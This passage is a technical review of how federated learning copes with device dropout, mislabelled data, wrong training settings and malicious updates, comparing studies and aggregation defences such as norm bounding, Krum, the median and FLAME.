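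GISKARD tolerates Byzantine devices only up to a quarter of the total, and its proof assumes that messages from honest devices arrive within a known time. Phones that drop out would violate this assumption. The protocol counts an invalid answer as a no and searches for the value at which more than half of all devices answer yes. If it also counted missing answers as no, and 40 of 100 honest phones were absent, it would need 51 yes answers from the remaining 60. It would then return the 85th percentile of their values, which could be far from the median.

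## Experiments with accidental faults

The proofs describe the worst a fault could do, and most accidents are milder. Researchers measure how much milder by training a model while disconnecting some devices, corrupting the labels on others or changing a setting. Most of these experiments use plain federated averaging without any defence. Their results look contradictory at first. One model got only slightly worse when nearly half of its devices had wrong labels, while another was ruined by a single device with a wrong setting.

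### A weed detector on three farms

*Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023) studied federated learning in rural areas, where power and network connections often fail. One application was a robot that finds weeds in pasture with a near-infrared camera and sprays them. The model had to tell ragwort, gorse, blackberry and grass apart. Site A had about 60,000 samples and site B about 30,000, and both had all four classes. Site C had only 6,000 samples, of grass and one of the weeds.

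The sites gained accuracy by cooperating. Training alone, site A reached 70% accuracy, site B 60% and site C 40%. Federated averaging reached 94% after 2,000 rounds and 96% after 10,000, compared with 99% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

Huang and colleagues then made one site at a time drop out at random. When site A took part in 75% of the rounds, accuracy hardly changed. When it took part in only 25%, accuracy fell by less than 15%, so the shared model was probably still better than a model site A could train alone. Making site B or C drop out in the same way reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

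These absences were frequent but usually short. A site that joins a quarter of 2,000 rounds still contributes about 500 times. Sites A and B each had all four classes, so losing one site never removed a class from training.

The researchers also separated failed uploads from failed downloads. For example, a robot with a low battery might keep receiving the shared model but stop sending its own. Failed uploads reduced accuracy by less than 4%, and failed downloads did more harm at every site and participation rate.

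Missed downloads do more harm than failed uploads, probably because a site that misses a download goes on training its old copy of the model. The sites in this system send whole models instead of changes, so the old copy pulls the average back towards an earlier state and towards that site's own data. McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging can fail when models have been trained separately, and each missed download lets the copies drift further apart. A failed upload only leaves the server with one fewer model to average.

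### Wrong labels and a wrong setting

For their second application, Huang and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 187 locations in Wellington, New Zealand. The pictures fall into 17 categories of very uneven size, and about a quarter show no animal. Many of the animals are small or camouflaged.

They evaluated the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example of a category than to a randomly chosen example from outside it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

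| Devices | Fault | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 0.90 |
| 15 | Wrong labels on 7 devices | 0.86 |
| 8 | None (the 7 devices removed) | 0.88 |
| 6 | One device with a learning rate of up to 0.004 | 0.88 |
| 6 | One device with a learning rate above 0.004 | 0.5 or less |
| 6 | One device with wrong labels and the normal learning rate | 0.88 |
| 6 | One device with wrong labels and 10 times the normal learning rate | 0.85 |

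Wrong labels on seven of the 15 devices lowered the AUROC by 0.04. Removing those devices recovered only half of the loss, because the model then had less data to learn from. Huang and colleagues don't say how many of each device's labels were wrong, and they give no margin of error, so differences as small as 0.02 could be partly due to chance.

The normal learning rate was 0.0001. Raising it on one of the six devices had little effect up to 0.004, which is 40 times the normal rate. Above that, the shared model never did better than guessing.

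### Why one wrong setting did more harm than many wrong labels

Unlike a wrong learning rate, which changes the length of a training step, a wrong label changes its direction. All the devices used Adam, a common training method that adjusts the length of each step. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced it, shows that no parameter moves by much more than the learning rate in one step, however large the gradient is. A device with wrong labels therefore sends an update of about the same size as the other devices' updates. Its update may even be smaller, because Adam takes shorter steps when the gradients from successive batches point in different directions, as they tend to when the labels are randomly wrong.

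Suppose that every device has the same weight and moves the model in proportion to its learning rate. Seven devices with wrong labels contribute seven units of movement, and eight honest devices contribute eight. The model still improves because the honest devices move it in roughly the same direction, while random mistakes partly cancel out. But in a group of six, one device with 40 times the normal learning rate contributes 40 units, eight times as much as the other five combined.

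This alone cannot explain the collapse, since the final AUROC was still normal at a learning rate of 0.004. A device that dominates the average may do little damage as long as its own training works and its labels are right. But above some learning rate, training usually breaks down because each step overshoots and makes the model worse. All the devices then start the next round from the dominant device's broken model. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their combined experiment fits it. Neither ten times the normal learning rate nor wrong labels on one device did any harm alone, but together they lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 and slowed training, presumably because the high rate gave the wrong labels more influence.

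A server could defend against this fault quite easily with norm bounding, which would shorten the oversized update to the same limit as the others. The faulty device would then have no more than about a sixth of the influence. Norm bounding would not protect against wrong labels. Huang and colleagues did not test any such defence, but still concluded that plain federated averaging should be the method of choice for unreliable rural networks with non-technical users. Their dropout results support this conclusion, but non-technical users are the most likely to get a setting wrong.

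### A simulation of 250 unreliable phones

Three farms are too few to show what happens when unreliability is spread over a large population. Wang and colleagues, who reported that 30% to 40% of OPPO's devices are undependable, also simulated 250 devices, from which the server chose 50 at random for each round. The devices trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, and each device had photographs from only two classes. Some devices were much more likely than others to stop before delivering their update, and the researchers varied the average failure rate from 10% to 60%.

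At an average failure rate of 30%, the model's accuracy after 500 rounds was 8.5 to 8.6 percentage points lower than with devices that never failed. The server and the devices also had to exchange between 41% and 45% more data before the model reached 45% accuracy. At a failure rate of 60%, they had to exchange more than twice as much data as with devices that never failed.

Part of the extra communication comes from sending the model to devices that then fail. If 30% of devices fail, the server has to send the model to about 1.43 devices for every update it receives. With one upload per successful device, the traffic per update rises from 2 transfers to 2.43, or by 21%. The rest of the increase must come from needing more updates to reach the same accuracy.

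The losses in accuracy were very uneven. At a failure rate of 40%, the model's accuracy was about 93% on the two best classes but only 27% to 31% on the three worst, which also had less training data. Among 50 devices examined, those that took part most often had accuracies of 69% to 76% on their own data, while the ten that hardly ever took part had 30% to 43%.

Unreliability probably does not explain the whole gap between classes. If the classes were spread over the devices at random, about 50 devices would hold each class, and their failures would largely average out. Some classes are also harder to recognise than others, even when every device is reliable. The gap between individual devices is easier to attribute to missing reports, because a device that never reports has no influence on the model.

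Moderate dropout did much less harm in *FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026), which also trained a model on CIFAR-10 but gave every device the same chance of dropping out in each round. With federated averaging, accuracy was 67.8% without dropout, 67.6% when 10% of devices dropped out and 66.6% when 20% did. This suggests that unequal participation does more harm than the number of missing updates, although the two experiments also used different models and divided the data differently.

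In the experiment by Kundroo and colleagues, accuracy fell to 39.8% at 50% dropout. Missing data cannot be the only cause, because two methods that weighted the remaining updates differently still reached about 64%. One of them gives more weight to devices whose models do well on a small set of test data held by the server. When few devices report, a single large and lopsided data set can dominate an ordinary weighted average. Weighting by test performance may prevent this, but it requires the server to have suitable test data.

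### Choosing dependable devices and saving their work

Wang and colleagues built a system called FLUDE to reduce these losses. It estimates how likely each device is to finish, based on its record. If device $i$ has finished $s_i$ times and failed $u_i$ times, its dependability is

$$R_i = \frac{2+s_i}{4+s_i+u_i}$$

A new device therefore starts at 0.5, and one with six successes and two failures has a dependability of 8/12, or 0.67. The added 2 and 4 keep one or two attempts from pushing the estimate close to 0 or 1.

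If the server always chose the most dependable devices, it would make unequal participation worse. FLUDE therefore lowers the priority of any device that has already taken part more often than average. If $q_i$ is the number of times that device $i$ has taken part and $Q$ is the average that random selection would give, the priority is

$$P_i = R_i\sqrt{\frac{Q}{q_i}} \quad \text{if } q_i > Q, \qquad P_i = R_i \quad \text{otherwise}$$

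For example, a device with a dependability of 0.9 that has taken part four times as often as average has a priority of 0.45, so it ranks below a device with a dependability of 0.6 and average participation. The server also reserves a share of places for devices it has never tried, which starts at 90% and falls to about 20% after 75 rounds.

FLUDE also saves the work of devices that fail. Each device regularly stores its partly trained model, so a phone that stops after 70% of its examples can later finish the remaining 30% without downloading the model again. If the saved model is too many rounds old, the server sends a fresh one, because an update based on an outdated model could skew the average. The server adjusts this age limit during training to balance accuracy against communication.

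The researchers tested FLUDE on 40 OPPO phones and 80 small Nvidia computers, divided into three groups with average failure rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. They compared it with four earlier systems. The table gives the best result from these four for each task. The score for advertisements is the AUROC as a percentage.

| Task | Final score, FLUDE | Final score, best earlier system | Hours to target, FLUDE | Hours to target, fastest earlier system |
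|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 87.5% | 86.4% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 73.3% | 72.0% | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| Spoken words | 82.4% | 82.1% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 83.4% | 81.8% | 2.1 | 2.6 |

FLUDE saves a good deal of time, but it is only slightly more accurate than the best earlier system. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy gain of 2.28 to 7.43 points over earlier systems, whereas the results show gains of 0.3 to 5.7 points. FLUDE also needed less communication. To reach 80% accuracy on the ten classes of photographs, it used 145 gigabytes, compared with 190 to 270 for the other systems.

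Most of the gain in accuracy came from choosing the devices. Replacing this step with random selection lowered the final score by 4 to 6 points on every task. Reusing saved models mainly reduced communication. It used 25% to 30% less traffic on two of the tasks than sending every selected device a fresh model, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. When devices always continued from their saved models, however old, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than with the age limit.

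FLUDE treats a device as dependable if it finishes training, whatever it sends. A phone that always finishes but uses a wrong learning rate would get a high rating and therefore more chances to spoil the model.

### When an organisation is missing

A server that works with many phones can replace one that goes missing, but it can't replace a missing hospital or energy company, which may have data that nobody else has. In *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026) simulated groups of four to eight such participants. They used six data sets, two each of photographs, tables and measurements from solar power stations. In each experiment, one participant was missing for most of the 30 rounds, taking part only in the first two, the middle two, the last two, or both the first two and the last two.

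The experiments also varied how unevenly the data was divided among the participants. In the milder cases, participants had different amounts of data and different proportions of each class. In the most extreme case, they had some classes in common, but each also had classes of its own.

When the missing participant returned, the model usually improved at once. When it left again, the model lost most of what it had learned within a few rounds, because the remaining participants kept adjusting it to their own data. Taking part at the end of training therefore helped more than taking part at the beginning. Taking part at both helped even more, but the model still didn't match one trained without any failure. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, had found this pattern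 with photographs alone.

There were exceptions. When the missing participant was the only one with data from a certain class, the timing of its absence made little difference. In one data set with only two classes, the model got worse when the participant came back near the end. That participant had more data than the others, mostly from one class, so its return probably pulled the model too far towards that class.

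Adding participants whose data resembled the absent participant's made the model more useful to that participant, but adding ones with new classes of their own could make it less useful. An operator who wants to protect against losing a hospital therefore needs another hospital with similar patients, and recruiting more hospitals without regard to their patients may not help.

### Why the damage can be invisible

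In many federated systems, each participant also tests the model on some of its own data, and the server combines the scores. A participant missing from training may also be missing from the test. Stricker and colleagues found that the combined score then overstates the model's performance, and that the overstatement grows with the differences between participants.

Suppose four hospitals each have 100 test images. The model was trained without the fourth hospital's data, so it gets 90 images right at each of the other three but only 30 at the fourth. Its true accuracy is 300 out of 400, or 75%. If the fourth hospital is also missing from the test, the server measures an accuracy of 270 out of 300, or 90%.

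Which classes are missing from the test data matters more than how many examples are missing. In the 2025 study, losing one participant reduced a 100-class test set from 4,311 examples to 1,850, but the score hardly changed because every class was still present. When the researchers divided the same classes more unevenly between the participants, the score was too high.

In *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) gave each of ten devices one class of photographs and measured accuracy only on the classes of devices that were still active. The measured accuracy was 73.5% with all ten devices active and 85% in a run with only one active device. If the nine missing classes had counted as errors, the score in that run would have been 8.5%.

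An inflated score can lead an operator to release a bad model. It can also cause software that ends training once the score stops improving to do so at the wrong time. If the absence is temporary, the operator can wait for the missing participant to return and test the model before releasing it. If it is permanent, the problem may go unnoticed until someone uses the model on data like the missing participant's.

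### Why the three studies reach different results

Stricker and colleagues dismiss Huang and colleagues' result that federated averaging withstands unreliable devices, arguing that the data had only minor skews and few classes. This objection is fair for the weed detector. Site C had only one type of weed, but the other sites had it too, so the model could always learn about it from them. But the wildlife data had 17 uneven categories, and the objection doesn't affect the finding about learning rates, which is a reason for caution.

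| Study | Devices or participants | How the data differ | Absence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, weeds | 3 | Two sites have every class | One site misses up to 75% of rounds, at random | Accuracy falls by less than 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation | 250 | Two of ten classes per device | 30% of attempts fail, some devices much more often | Accuracy falls by about 8.5 points |
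| Stricker and colleagues | 4 to 8 | From moderate differences to classes that only one participant has | One participant misses 26 or 28 of 30 rounds | From little change to a lasting loss |

The number of devices alone does not explain these results. The weed detector performed well with only three sites, where each absence removes a large part of the data, while the model trained across 250 devices lost considerable accuracy even though no single device matters much. More devices help only if those that report have the same kinds of data as those that don't.

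Data skew explains more of the difference between these results. When a device failed in the weed detector experiment, another device still held data for each of its classes, but in the most extreme experiments by Stricker and colleagues, some classes had no such substitute. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, many devices held each class, but each device had so few classes that the mix of data changed from round to round.

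The length of the absence also matters, though Stricker and colleagues do not mention it in their criticism. The weed sites came and went at random over thousands of rounds, so the model had little time to forget. In Stricker and colleagues' own experiments, the missing participant was usually away for at least 14 consecutive rounds, and for up to 28. It was also usually the participant with the most data, which is close to the worst case for a single failure. An operator should expect results more like the weed detector's if hospitals lose their connection for an hour, but not if the largest hospital leaves for good.

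### Missing and wrong updates compared

Under plain federated averaging, a missing update at worst prevents the model from learning from the absent device's data. The harm from a wrong update is unbounded, as the proofs show and the experiment with learning rates confirms. But many wrong updates are only slightly wrong, and a server that rejects them also loses whatever is useful in them.

Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, tested when rejecting devices is worthwhile. The server selected ten of 100 devices per round. In one experiment, ten of the 100 devices had data from only a few of the classes, and excluding them made the model less accurate. In another, 80 devices had systematic label errors, such as labeling every example of one class as the next. Excluding these could raise accuracy considerably, even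 though only 20 devices remained.

The researchers knew which devices to leave out, but a real server would have to identify them. Tsai and colleagues propose that the server test each device's model on the server's own data and prefer devices with high scores. They acknowledge that a low score can mean either wrong labels or unusual data that the model needs, such as the kangaroo pictures on Australian phones.

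Removing a few devices with mislabelled data often improves results only slightly. In the wildlife experiment, the improvement was 0.02. *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), a study of dental X-rays, also found only a slight improvement when the server excluded the one participant with wrong labels.

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. Tsai and colleagues compared several kinds of wrong label, and replacing a class's label with the next one in the list consistently did the most damage. When they shifted seven of the ten classes this way, the model failed to learn. Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, tested 496 combinations of faults, attacks, data and aggregation rules, and ran each ten times. With federated averaging, noisy images, deleted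 examples and unbalanced classes had little effect. Copying examples of one class and labelling them as another was the only simulated accident that caused noticeable damage, and only with medical images.

Eslami Abyane and colleagues left out wrong training settings because they considered it unlikely that a single device would have one when all devices run the same code. That is reasonable for Google's phones but not for farms or hospitals that configure their own software. In the study by Huang and colleagues, wrong training settings did more harm than any other accident.

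Bad data can also severely damage a model when the labels and settings are correct. In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025) used ten devices to train a model to classify images of human tissue. They added blood cells, grease spots and similar flaws to the training images on three of the devices. Without a defence, the model's performance fell by 50% to 60%. The researchers had chosen flaws that would have a large effect, so the result does not show how harmful such flaws usually are. It does show that results with mild label errors do not apply to all bad data.

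In this case, Multi-Krum, set to discard three updates per round, restored accuracy to 93%. The researchers then varied the number of faulty updates. Four devices had flawed images, and each sent a bad update with a probability of 75%. The average was still three per round, but in 32% of rounds all four were faulty and at least one got through. Accuracy with Multi-Krum fell to 62%. Konstantin and colleagues' method kept it at 93%. This method compares the directions of the devices' models and looks for the largest gap between normal and unusual ones, so it doesn't need a fixed number of updates to discard. However, all the devices had similar data, which makes faulty ones easier to recognise.

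If a server reliably rejects wrong updates, they have the same effect as missing ones. In experiments with *AuditFL* (2026), a system that checks updates against agreed rules before combining them, invalid updates and dropouts reduced the number of usable updates by about the same amount. Even when half of the devices failed, about 25 updates per round remained and training continued. Such rules can easily catch an update that is far too large, for example because of a wrong learning rate, but an update based on wrong labels may not break any of them.

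## Experiments with malicious devices

Unlike an accidental fault, an attacker can choose the update that will do the most damage. Researchers simulate malicious devices during training to measure how much this matters. Some conclude that federated learning is already safe in practice, while others conclude that hardly any defence is reliable. They disagree partly because they assume the attacker controls very different shares of the devices, from one in 10,000 to nearly half.

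### Two kinds of harm

Malicious devices can lower a model's overall accuracy, which researchers call an untargeted attack, or they can plant a chosen error in a model that otherwise works. A common kind of planted error is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a car's vision system might misread stop signs only when they have a particular sticker. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* uses "Byzantine attack" only for untargeted attacks, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

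Accidental faults can easily cause a general loss of accuracy, as a wrong learning rate did in the wildlife experiment. They can also cause a narrow error, such as when many devices label every example of one class as another. A backdoor is much less likely to arise by accident, because the training data must repeatedly pair the same trigger with the same wrong answer. This could happen if a clinic's scanner stamped a logo on its images and the clinic mislabelled them, but nobody would have chosen that error or would know how to exploit it.

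A backdoor is hard to find by testing because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger. A small drop in overall accuracy can also go unnoticed. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

### How many phones an attacker could control

Earlier experiments with untargeted attacks usually made 20% to 50% of the devices malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that such shares are unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. To write false updates directly, the attacker has to break into each phone. Buying that many phones for this purpose, at about $25 each, would cost more than $6 billion.

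An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app, but would still have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the keyboard app. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that such an attacker could use the same access to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of the phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

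They concluded that an attacker could realistically write the updates of up to 0.01% of devices. They set the limit at 0.1% for an attacker who only tampers with the training data, which doesn't require breaking into the app. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not measurements. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price. The argument also applies only to attackers, since a bug in an app can reach most phones at no cost.

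### What one device in 10,000 did to an average

Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated attacks within these limits on a server that used plain averaging.

| Data | Devices | Selected per round | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of devices tamper with data | 0.01% of devices send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
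| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that federated learning is "highly robust" in practice, even with plain averaging. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in the error rate on FEMNIST from 16.6% to 26.6%. They also call a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service, because a competitor could benefit. By that standard, plain averaging failed on all three data sets.

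The size of the loss is also uncertain. The table uses the figures from the paper's introduction, but the results section reports a loss of about two points from false updates on FEMNIST. For data tampering, the results section reports a loss of about five points, while the introduction gives two.

### Why this does not refute the proof

Yin and colleagues write that a single Byzantine machine can skew a simple average by any amount, and Shejwalkar and colleagues present their results as contradicting such claims. But the proof behind those claims concerns a round in which a Byzantine device reports, and in most rounds of the experiment no Byzantine device did.

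On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the devices is three or four. The server selected 50 devices in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 in total, so it should have selected a malicious device only two or three times. The chance that it never selected one is about 8%. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 devices is a tenth of a device, so 0.01% is presumably the chance that each selected device is malicious. The expected number of malicious selections is then the same as on FEMNIST.

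When the server does select a malicious device, the result matches the proof. In a test with 1% malicious devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that selecting a single one prevented any further learning under plain averaging. The reported accuracy can still look good because they scored each run by its highest accuracy in any round. If a false update ruins the model in round 200, the score is the best result from the first 199 rounds. This measure has some value, since an operator who kept a copy of every model could go back to the best one. But training could not safely continue until the operator found a way to block such updates.

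Larger rounds are also more likely to include a malicious device. With 500 phones per round and 0.01% of them malicious, about one round in 20 includes a malicious phone. With 6,500 updates per round, as in the training of Google's Japanese keyboard model, nearly half of rounds would include one. Sampling therefore protected the average in these experiments mainly because the rounds were small and there were few of them.

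*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* proposes a stricter measure, the average result over the last tenth of the rounds. A model that collapsed halfway through training would score badly on it.

### Low-cost defences against a small attack

The claim of robustness is much better supported when the server uses a defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, using attacks they had adapted to each rule. Even with 1% of devices malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. Norm bounding, which only shortens long updates, did about as well as the more complicated rules. It did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST with 10% of devices malicious.

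Another experiment ran for 5,000 training rounds with 0.1% of the devices malicious, to test whether small effects would build up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. Norm bounding lost up to five points, so a patient attacker may still do noticeable harm.

Capping the number of examples per device was an even simpler way to limit the damage from data tampering. The strongest attacks gave each malicious device tens of thousands of false examples, while an honest device had about 20 to 50, and more false examples produce a longer update. With a cap of 100 times the average, data tampering had a negligible effect under every robust rule. The cap works only if the attacker has not broken into the app, because malicious software could ignore it.

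More recent work also suggests that attacks by a small share of devices are less effective than earlier experiments implied. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* simulated 100 devices with different data, processors and connections, and made 1% to 10% of them malicious. The server selected ten devices at random for each round and had no defence. The attacks became less stable and depended more on the data set, and several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model they were meant to corrupt secretly. Many earlier experiments had let a fixed number of malicious devices take part in every round. With random selection, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 devices to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round of ten.

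Yet many operators lack even a simple defence. The same study lists 14 federated learning platforms, and only three include a robust rule such as Krum.

### The price of a defence when nobody attacks

A robust rule discards or weakens some honest updates in every round, even without an attack. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 without malicious devices, plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm bounding each reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum reached 46.9% and RSA 35.6%. Krum was therefore far less accurate without an attack than plain averaging was under attack (82.9%).

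Krum probably did so badly because it keeps one of the 25 updates each round, and that update reflects only about 50 photographs with an uneven mix of classes. Another rule that, like RSA, relies on signs did equally badly, with an accuracy of 35.1%.

The trimmed mean may reduce accuracy even when no device is malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues define it as discarding as many values at each end as there are malicious devices in the round. If they applied this definition in rounds without malicious devices, the rule discarded nothing and was the same as plain averaging. In practice, a server's operator does not know that no device is malicious, so the server has to keep trimming.

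Malkani (2026) avoided this problem in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* by having the server always allow for at least one malicious participant, even when all were honest. He used three medical datasets from separate institutions: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. The table compares his results with those for CIFAR-10. In his columns, the server allows for one malicious participant and every institution has the same weight.

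| Rule | CIFAR-10, 1,000 devices | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 86.6 | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | – | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | Not valid | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Median | 84.2 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 84.6 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
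| Krum | 46.9 | Not valid | 69.0 | 23.2 |

The percentage scores do not all measure the same thing. For breast cancer, the score is the share of patient pairs for which the model correctly predicts who survives longer, so guessing gives 50%. For skin lesions, it is the accuracy averaged over lesion types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

The trimmed mean now lowers performance by three points on skin lesions and one and a half on breast cancer. Krum again lowers it the most, centred clipping hardly lowers it, and several of the rules improve the result on heart disease. These experiments used simple models. The breast cancer test data included only 32 deaths, so small differences in that column mean little.

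### Which hospital pays

A robust rule reduces the influence of unusual updates, and with so few participants, researchers can see whose updates those are. Malkani found that the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping all gave the least influence to institutions whose updates were far from the others, whatever their size. Whether the smallest hospital lost influence therefore depended on the data.

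On heart disease, the robust rules gave the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 patients in the training data, between about half and two thirds of an equal share of influence. On skin lesions, the median cut the influence of the largest centre, which held 53% of the images, to about half of an equal share, while the smallest centre gained influence. Under the geometric median, accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 77% to 91%, although the model got worse overall.

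A client with less influence doesn't always get a worse model. Compared with plain averaging, the median raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8% on heart disease, but lowered accuracy at the worst-served centre from 43.8% to 37.1% on skin lesions.

Weighting centres by their number of examples, as federated averaging does, can make median aggregation perform much worse. A weighted median is the value at which the accumulated weight reaches one half. If one centre holds 53% of the weight, the weighted median is always that centre's value, and the other five have no influence. On skin lesions, this lowered accuracy at the second-largest centre from 74% under weighted averaging to 43%. Taking part improved accuracy at each of the smaller centres by less than one point.

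Malkani therefore recommends counting each institution equally while removing suspicious values, then applying the weights to the remaining values. He also recommends unweighted centred clipping.

### When the largest hospital is malicious

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test false updates from organisations because they considered it unlikely that an attacker could break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and remain there throughout training. Contracts and maintenance reduce the risk of an attack, but they do not rule out a miscalibrated scanner or a label conversion error, which Malkani lists among the possible causes of Byzantine updates.

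When a hospital sends false updates, the other hospitals also lose the honest updates it would have sent. Malkani separated these two effects by training each model three times: with all hospitals honest, with one absent, and with that same hospital malicious. The difference between the first two runs is the effect of losing the hospital's data, and the difference between the last two is the damage from the attack.

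The table shows the results for skin lesions when the largest centre was malicious, averaged over several kinds of attack.

| Rule | All honest | Largest centre absent | Largest centre malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 49.6 | 39.0 | 30.5 |
| Median | 44.3 | 36.8 | 33.0 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | 39.0 | 36.1 |
| Weighted median | 48.9 | 37.5 | 12.4 |

The median and centred clipping blocked most of the attack, and most of the loss under these rules comes from the missing data. Readers who compare only the first and last columns might mistake this loss for a failure of the rules. The weighted median failed because the malicious centre controlled the result.

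In the table, the median does 5.3 points worse than averaging if every centre is honest and 2.5 points better if the largest centre attacks, so it is worthwhile only if attacks or serious faults are common. Centred clipping does 0.2 points worse than averaging in the first case and 5.6 points better in the second.

On the heart disease data, the defences hardly helped. With one of the four hospitals malicious, plain averaging reached 64.3% on average, and the unweighted robust rules reached between 64.1% and 65.0%. With so few participants, the honest ones may agree too little for any rule to work well.

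### Random errors and coordinated attacks

Making devices send random numbers simulates something close to an accident, whereas a coordinated attack uses knowledge of the other updates. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds using FLPoison, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. They tested these with two data sets, two training methods and two levels of data heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 settings. Unlike Shejwalkar and colleagues, they let every device take part in every round and made a large share of them malicious, such as four out of 20.

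Two of the attacks resemble faults. In one, the malicious devices replace their updates with random noise, as a defective processor might. In the other, they reverse the sign of their updates, which could also result from a programming error. The coordinated attacks use the updates of other devices. Some keep the false updates within the normal spread of the honest ones, and others are designed to get past a particular aggregation rule. The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over the defences.

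| Malicious updates | Handwritten digits, similar data on all devices | Handwritten digits, different data | Photographs, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 93% | 71% |
| Random noise | 62% | 72% | 50% |
| Reversed signs | 66% | 49% | 54% |
| Designed to get past Krum | 72% | 50% | 51% |
| Kept close to honest updates (two attacks) | 89% | 28% | 66% |

Crude attacks were often as harmful as sophisticated ones, and on photographs random noise did more damage than most other attacks. Staying close to honest updates helps an attacker avoid rejection, but it also limits how much each update can change the model.

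The relative damage from these attacks depends on how much the devices' data differ. When all devices had similar data, the two attacks that stayed close to honest updates lowered accuracy on the digits by only about nine points. When the data differed, they lowered it by about 65 points, while random noise did less damage than it had with similar data. This fits the proofs, since a coordinated attacker can more easily disguise harmful updates when honest updates vary more, but random noise doesn't exploit that variation. On photographs, the same two attacks also did more damage when the data differed, but the increase was much smaller.

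The averages understate the strength of coordinated attacks because they include defences that a given attack was not designed to beat. A real attacker who knew the server's rule could choose the attack that works best against it. According to Zhang and colleagues, rules based on robust statistics, such as Krum and the median, counter the crude attacks effectively. These attacks still do harm when the defence only looks for outliers.

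The results for random noise are also weak evidence of how much damage accidents usually do, because an accident would match this experiment only if a fifth or more of the devices sent nothing but noise in every round.

Coordination can also do harm that does not show in the average accuracy across all participants. In one of Malkani's attacks on the heart disease model, the malicious hospital kept its updates within the normal spread of the honest ones. This attack lowered average accuracy the least of all his attacks. It had no noticeable effect on the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but under the median, accuracy at that hospital fell by 9.5 points. The attack slightly shifts the middle value for each parameter, which affects the median much more than plain averaging because the median uses only the middle values. A defence against large errors can therefore make a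 model more vulnerable to small, well-chosen ones.

Coordinated attacks are harder to carry out than these simulations suggest. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues that an attacker who needs to see the honest updates first would have to wait for the slowest of them, and might then miss the deadline. Malicious devices can more easily pool what they know, but this gives them only a rough picture of the honest updates.

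### Defences against planted errors

The same benchmark shows that a rule may protect general accuracy but do little against planted errors. The table gives the accuracy and the attacker's success rate for handwritten digits and photographs. A good defense keeps accuracy high and the success rate low.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks (digits / photographs) | Success rate of planted errors (digits / photographs) |
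|---|---|---|
| None (averaging) | 62% / 57% | 77% / 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% / 62% | 69% / 62% |
| Norm bounding | 78% / 65% | 76% / 55% |
| Median | 73% / 69% | 42% / 55% |
| Multi-Krum | 57% / 65% | 33% / 9% |
| FLAME | 77% / 67% | 22% / 18% |
| FLTrust | 92% / 72% | 19% / 46% |

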